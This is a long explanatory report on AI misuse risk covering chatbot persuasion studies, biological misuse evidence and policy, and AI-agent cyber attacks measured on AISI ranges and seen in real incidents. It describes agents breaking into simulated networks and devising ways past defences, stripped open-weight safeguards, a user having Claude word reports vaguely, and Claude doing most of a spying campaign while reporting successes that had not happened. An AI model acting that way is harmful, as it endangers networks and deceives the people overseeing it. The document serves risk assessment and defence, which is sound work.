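The effects mostly disappear over several months. In the 2025 conversation experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues, who tested a different model on a single issue, found that 57% remained after five weeks. The contest with experts had the longest follow-up. Researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

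Such results support the sceptics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even with AI everywhere, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The results probably also overstate how persuasive the chatbots are, because participants had agreed to take part and were paid for it. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through a paid survey site were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta's adverts.

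Changing people's opinions may also not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money. But the effects on opinions and actions could be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions worked less well on actions.

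There are reasonable replies to the sceptics. The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since people had months to forget which view the chatbot had argued for. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI, so labelling chatbots as AI may not protect people. Chen's chatbots, from 2024 and early 2025, were only as persuasive as campaign adverts, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than such adverts.

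The best reply may be that a campaign reaching voters in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only for days, and none of the follow-ups suggests that it would vanish that quickly. A campaign could also talk to the same people repeatedly, though nobody has yet tested whether this would sustain or strengthen the effect.

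## Biological misuse: general chatbots and specialised design tools

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and skilled people, while a propaganda campaign needs little beyond text and an audience. For biological misuse, the hardware that a model runs on may therefore matter much less than how much the model can help with the laboratory work.

General chatbots learn biology along with everything else in their training text. Training them takes a great deal of compute, but answering a question takes very little. Biological design tools are models trained mainly on protein or DNA data. Some predict how a protein folds or what a change to a gene will do, and others propose new molecules. Universities and companies build them, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading chatbot. The usual fear is that chatbots could help untrained people copy a known weapon,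 while design tools could help trained people make something new.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of what chatbots add to practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without chatbots. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

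Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed it, so chatbots made no detectable difference.

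The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots may therefore have made beginners somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, but a modest gain is most likely. The estimated probability that they helped at all was 86%.

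The trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The failure to find a difference is weak evidence that chatbots don't help beginners, and somewhat stronger evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't greatly increase what beginners could do.

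This chatbot use took little compute. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Processing them with the 30-billion-parameter example model from the first section would take 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or three and a half minutes of arithmetic on one H100. A model that needed a hundred times as much calculation per token would take about six hours. People who used the chatbots more were not detectably better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

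Part of the problem was that beginners couldn't tell when a chatbot was wrong. In one task the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and the chatbot group requested the correct ones about as often as the group without chatbots. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what the hands are doing. Over the eight weeks, the people with chatbots came to find them less helpful, while the people without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

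The trial could understate the present risk. Participants used models from mid-2025 and had four hours of training in using chatbots. Two in five of those with chatbots never uploaded a picture of their work. A more skilled user with a newer model might get much more help. But the trial also made the job easier than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

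### Plans on paper and work at the bench

Earlier studies mostly asked people to write plans. A 2024 RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Hong and colleagues note that by 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

The beginners in the laboratory trial used models of that generation and got much less help from them than such scores would suggest. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask.

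The written tests are also becoming harder to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard test questions no longer reveal much about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory are closest to real risks. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes such tests, calls it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

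### OpenAI's worst-case test and what came after it

A developer can put filters around a closed model, as Anthropic does, but an open-weight model has to be safe enough without them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it a web browser. The company's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below the company's "High" level of biological risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took both findings as support for releasing gpt-oss.

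This was a stricter test than asking whether the model refuses bad requests, because it assumed a skilled and determined misuser. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters and needs about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single H100. The test result was reassuring only briefly, because open models have since moved well past o3 in general ability and few of their developers have run a similar test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

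*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing models that anyone can modify. The paper reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

Some developers do publish a biological assessment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates a new open model as having a "Limited" effect on biological risk and compares it with a dozen other open models, including gpt-oss. Each knowledge question was a single exchange without tools, so the results measure the model's knowledge but reveal much less about what a skilled user could get it to do over a week.

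Comparing a new model with those already available is sensible for a single decision, since withholding another equally capable model protects nobody. But it works badly across many releases. If every developer asks only whether its own model adds much to what people can already download, the capability available for misuse can rise a long way in small steps without anyone deciding whether the total increase is acceptable.

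RAND's more recent work suggests that the level is already high. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, told a RAND interviewer that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial", but gave no scores or costs. Her description could easily be consistent with the lag of six to ten months that the general measurements show.

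So an open-weight model's refusal rate makes little difference to a determined misuser, but it may still matter for casual ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models on dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate.

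*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models misses the real weakness, because closed models are also exposed when developers let customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning does expose closed models, but a company that offers it can inspect the customer's training data, test the resulting model and close the account. Nobody can do any of that for a model on a private server.

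### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows in unusual detail what an AI company can notice about how people use its models. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that anyone intended harm.

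The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a naturally occurring virus more harmful. It was to take place at a military institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians. Anthropic investigated and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

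In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on the stronger models had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour. The filter allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

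The last two cases involved toxins that also have medical uses, and the filter let most of that work through, as designed. In one, the researcher asked Claude to describe the materials vaguely in official progress reports.

A hardware monitor would have found nothing in any of these cases, because an hour's work on a grant application has no noticeable effect on a data centre's power use. Anthropic relied on the content of the requests, the institutions they mentioned and the links between accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the disclosure was possible partly because Anthropic runs its models itself. If the same scientists had used an open-weight model on a university server, no AI company would have known.

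Seeing the misuse did not always stop it, since some users came back after a ban or took their requests to other companies' models.

The five cases are also a small and deliberate selection. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned for all reasons in the first half of 2026. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. No outsider has checked its reading of the cases. Anthropic concludes that access to advanced biology should go through developers who verify their users. That conclusion suits a company that sells closed models, though it may still be right. But verifying users would mean keeping records of what they ask, and many honest scientists would not want an AI company to hold their unpublished work.

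The people in these cases had training, colleagues and laboratories, so a chatbot saves them time on work they could already do. The trial with beginners measured a different kind of help, and nobody has published a comparable trial with trained biologists.

### Design tools and the line at 10²³ FLOP

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate compute threshold meant to cover biological design tools. It told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

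By the rule of thumb for training, the leading tools took on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with Nvidia and several universities in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Each letter is one token, so training took 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about half as much.

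| Model or legal line | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | About 3 × 10²¹ |
| **The 2023 order's line for biological data** | **10²³** |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, original version | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **The 2023 order's general line** | **10²⁶** |

Evo 2 used more than twenty times the compute set by the biological threshold, but only about a tenth as much as GPT-4. A general threshold that covers only the largest chatbots excludes every tool in the table.

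The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, would have applied to the two largest tools, but reaching it doesn't take much hardware. A thousand H100s could do that much computation in about three days, and one server with eight H100s could do it in about a year. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000, which a university research grant could cover. Anyone enforcing such a threshold would have to monitor many ordinary research groups as well as a few giant companies.

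Many useful tools also took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the study of proteins, used about a thirtieth of that. EvolutionaryScale kept the largest ESM3 private and published a version with 1.4 billion parameters. A model of that size would need to train on 12 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, over six times as many as the largest version used. If training methods for biological models improve as fast as Epoch AI estimates for AI in general, about sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²³ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10²⁰ by late 2026. But nobody has shown that they improve that fast, and a shortage of biological data may limit progress more than compute does.

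Training compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. A small model trained on the most hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on everything else. The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Webster et al., 2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, rated tools individually. It put 13 of 57 leading tools in the category most in need of action, and 8 of those 13 were fully open.

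Running a design tool takes even less compute than training one. Evo 2 also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version, whose 14 GB file fits on a gaming graphics card. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins took at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take an H100 about 40 minutes. More compute produces more candidate molecules, but someone still has to make each promising one and test whether it does what the model predicted.

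Design tools have required more expertise than chatbots because they are awkward to use without training in biology and programming, but that gap is narrowing. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents built on chatbots can carry out the first steps of working with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested barriers meant to stop agents from using the tools in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* and found them ineffective. Completing the first steps is still far from producing a finished design, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing design ability directly.

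### How far AI can help with the physical steps

Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Experiments take days or weeks, living material fails for reasons that are hard to see, and a wrong prediction is discovered only when someone runs the experiment. Faster chips don't speed up this lab work. Even with the materials supplied, only 9 of the 153 beginners finished the core tasks.

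Whether this is reassuring depends on how many stages of an attack AI can help with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI makes one stage certain and doesn't affect the others, the overall chance rises to only about 6%. But if AI raises the chance at every stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, more than five times the original.

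*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Sceptics tend to assume that AI supplies information but leaves the physical work unchanged. The paper argues that chatbots can also help with practical skills, because a skill that seems impossible to put into words can often be broken into smaller parts that a model can explain.

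The laboratory trial's results partly support both sides. Over half of the beginners without chatbots learned to grow cells with no teacher, although experts had expected that task to depend on skills people learn from a mentor. The later tasks were much harder than the experts expected. The modest gain from chatbots did not visibly multiply across tasks, since the pooled estimate was 1.32 for the core tasks together, about the same as for a single task.

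The sceptics have the stronger argument about beginners using the models of 2025, but their argument is weaker for the models of late 2026. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) claims that chatbots can now give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. Developers' own assessments are more guarded but also suggest that newer models pose more risk. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes the test SecureBio used, reports that Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training make progress towards known weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next level, which concerns experts and new weapons. The company says it was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it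 can no longer say this of its current models.

Guerra, who takes the risk seriously, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If open-weight models follow closed ones in biology with the usual lag, models as capable as those Anthropic is now unsure about will be available to download during 2027.

### Checking DNA orders and protecting data

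A person who has run a model in private still has to obtain physical things, some of which come from companies such as gene-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order. These firms can screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested DNA with sequences known to be dangerous before making anything. The 2023 executive order that set the 10²³ FLOP threshold also called for a framework for this screening.

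Unlike any control on chips, screening works the same way whether the customer used a chatbot on a home computer, a design tool on a university server or only a textbook. It also affects only a small part of the economy. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends also checking the records of how a design was developed before anyone makes the DNA. It lists enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment as another priority.

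Screening is one of four layers in the strategy that Guerra's team at RAND has proposed. The others are limits on access to dangerous information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly to an attack and identify who carried it out. She expects a model's safeguards to stop a lone amateur at best. The prospect of early detection and blame might deter a government with a weapons programme, but this relies on disease monitoring and forensic work, neither of which depends on who owns the chips.

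Controls on data apply before a model is trained. Training a chatbot to refuse a question leaves the knowledge inside it. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training text, users can get much less of it from the model, even after somebody strips its safeguards. SecureBio has supplied lists of dangerous topics for this purpose, and developers have used them for several frontier models. The Evo 2 team similarly left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

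*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological models, warns that further training can restore part of what a developer filtered out. It recommends several layers of safeguards, including methods that make a published model harder to retrain. These methods are still experimental, and Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant models will ever exist.

Restoring the missing knowledge requires the missing data, so the data is worth guarding. The most sensitive results come from a limited number of laboratories, and a misuser can't rent this data by the hour like chips. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that recognised scientists could use the datasets most vulnerable to misuse while most biological data stayed public. *BioTIER* similarly argues that most policies on the models themselves offer access either to everybody or to nobody, with little guidance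 on access for verified researchers.

Biologists share data freely because it speeds up the search for treatments, and every such tier restricts that sharing. A student in a poor country without a well-known institution behind her may find it hardest to prove that she is a legitimate user. Tiers can also only protect unpublished data, because a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded is as hard to recall as a model's weights.

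## Cyber attacks: open-weight models on rented servers and the closed frontier

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. It can carry out much of an attack on a computer network by itself, and the attack needs no laboratory. A better model or a larger computing budget therefore leads to harm more directly than it does in biology.

The hardware an attack needs depends mostly on the target. Cheap open-weight models on rented servers are good enough against badly protected networks, and attackers already use them. Only closed models are known to have broken into the best-protected network AISI has built.

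### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from American companies. It chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber work when it came out.

One part of the comparison was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical person with little background in security, 25 require someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require an expert.

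The other part used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
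| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber work as Opus 4.6.

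The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each V4-Pro run would probably get less far.

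Those prices are for services that share machines among many customers. Someone who wants privacy has to rent whole servers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 that way, loading the downloaded weights onto cloud servers with Nvidia chips newer than the H100. It used a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter and found no significant loss of performance on two benchmarks. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for biological models, a server with eight H100s costs $384 a day. The largest open-weight models need more than one server. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed, would take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so it needs at least three such servers, at about $1,150 a day.

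The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. It has a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no defensive software and nobody watching, and it doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A more important limitation is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

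### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model gets a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. The score counts how many stages the model reaches.

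The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The difference was starkest at the top level, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models had finished in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it a way into the network.

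Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 was a little more selective, as CAISI found that it refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. As with biology questions, these differences hardly matter for anyone who has downloaded the weights.

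Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after delaying it for two weeks of extra safety tests. Evaluators agree that it was then the best open-weight model for cyber work, but disagree on how far it was behind the closed frontier. CAISI's parent agency estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months, using an index that Epoch AI built from several cyber benchmarks.

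The difference of two or three months between the estimates matters more than it usually would. If both lags are measured back from GLM-5.3's release, a four-month lag puts open-weight models level with the closed frontier of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while a lag of six or seven months puts them level with that of January or February, before the jump. The estimates therefore differ on whether open-weight models had already made the jump that AISI was unsure about.

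Test results don't settle how close open-weight models are to the closed frontier. Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. But in tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in Irregular's other tests, although the scenarios were not identical.

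The most plausible reading is that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up on single flaws but remained well behind on long attacks. AISI saw the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the test results also support his view.

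### What a larger token budget adds

An agent repeatedly reads what has happened so far, chooses an action and uses a tool, and every round uses tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single run, about 70 times what the heaviest chatbot user in the biology trial used in eight weeks. A score on a cyber range therefore depends on inference compute as well as the model. With a tenth of the tokens, the same model might not get far enough to do any damage.

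AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it used. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled before reaching its token limit. AISI couldn't tell whether stalls like this happen because the model lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

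More tokens didn't help the open-weight models catch up on the short tasks either. When AISI repeated that comparison with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit, and a larger set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models matched the same closed models as before.

An attacker can also use tokens to make more attempts. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The best closed model on The Last Ones succeeds in seven runs out of ten, so it would need two runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. Kimi K3 succeeds in one run out of ten and would need 22, which would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run.

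This takes far less hardware than a data centre. For the 30-billion-parameter example model, one run takes 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is just over four hours of arithmetic for an H100. A server with eight H100s could do twenty-two runs in about half a day. A model capable of finishing the attack would be much larger, and generating text is slower than the bare arithmetic suggests, so several servers for several days is a more realistic guess.

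But with only one success in ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. At 1%, the attacker would need about 230 runs. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but a model that lacks the knowledge needed for step 18 will probably fail there every time.

Retrying also helps much less when defenders are monitoring the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run has a 10% chance of success, and that defenders notice half of the failed runs and shut the attacker out when they do. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, however many more runs the attacker can afford. With a model that succeeds 70% of the time, it is about 82%. Extra compute can make up for a weaker model on an unmonitored network, but on a monitored one the attacker may be shut out before making enough attempts.

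The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends measures that exploit this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists limits on requests per account, and decoys that no legitimate user would touch. A decoy gives early warning, and an agent that pursues it wastes tokens and attempts.

### Are cheap models enough to find software flaws?

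Cheap models may already be good at finding the flaws that attackers exploit. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security published a test of seven models on web applications built for the purpose, each with 14 planted flaws. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

| Model | Flaws found per run | Cost per confirmed flaw |
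|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 86% | $9.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Not among the top three | $31.85 |

GLM-5.3 was also the only model that found every flaw at least once in three runs. The applications were new, so no model could have seen them in training. This matters because in another flaw-finding test, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had relied partly on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

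A Security's result shows that a cheap model can find ordinary flaws when the surrounding software is good. The company ran every model in its own four-agent system and gave each model the same 100 leads to check, so none had to work out where to look. Its cost figures leave out the search for those leads and several other expenses. It tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model. A low price also doesn't mean a model would fit on a gaming card, and none of these results shows what a home computer could do.

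Closed frontier models still stand out in the stages of an attack that come after finding a flaw. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the clearest evidence. Zero Energy is a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI designed it with an American security firm, and the NCSC reviewed its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong protections and no deliberate way in. The model's goal was to take control of the research part of the network.

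AISI spent five months building its hardened cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

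A newer model completed, for less than $200, an attack that an older one could not complete at the budgets AISI tried. The number of tokens was of the same order as in a run on The Last Ones, so the improvement came from the model, not from a huge increase in inference compute. AISI says the models devised and tested their own ideas for getting past the defences, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges.

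The test conditions limit what the two Astra models' success shows. AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and some Windows defences were off for technical reasons. Few real companies have such a small network with nothing in the cloud. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results, which it calls a floor.

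Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside test, was less alarming. It found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on Zero Energy. If that result carries over to real networks, the newest models are much better at breaking in but little better at avoiding detection, and a good security team is still useful against them.

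AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so any estimate of how far GLM-5.3 would get is a guess. Its record on Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggests that it would not finish.

### Who noticed the real attacks

Two cases from 2025 show how an attacker's choice of model affects the chance of detection. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

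The attackers needed no AI hardware of their own. Anthropic spotted the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and told the affected organisations. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of most of the details, including how much of the work the model did.

In the other case, the Ukrainian government's computer incident response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that someone had emailed malicious software to government officials. The software sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through a hosting service run by Hugging Face. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

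Hugging Face could have noticed what Anthropic noticed, but it serves many models made by other companies, and its customers can move elsewhere. A model with 32 billion parameters also fits on a single large gaming graphics card. Anthropic could see the campaign on its closed model while it was going on, whereas the Ukrainian defenders had to find the software on the systems it targeted.

Attacks of the second kind seem to be getting more common. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software originally meant for authorised security testing and run it with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models that they buy access to from illegal resellers. The developer of a closed model can still see the resold requests, but they appear to come from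 the reseller's accounts.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The attack in Britain left some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days, according to Engadget.

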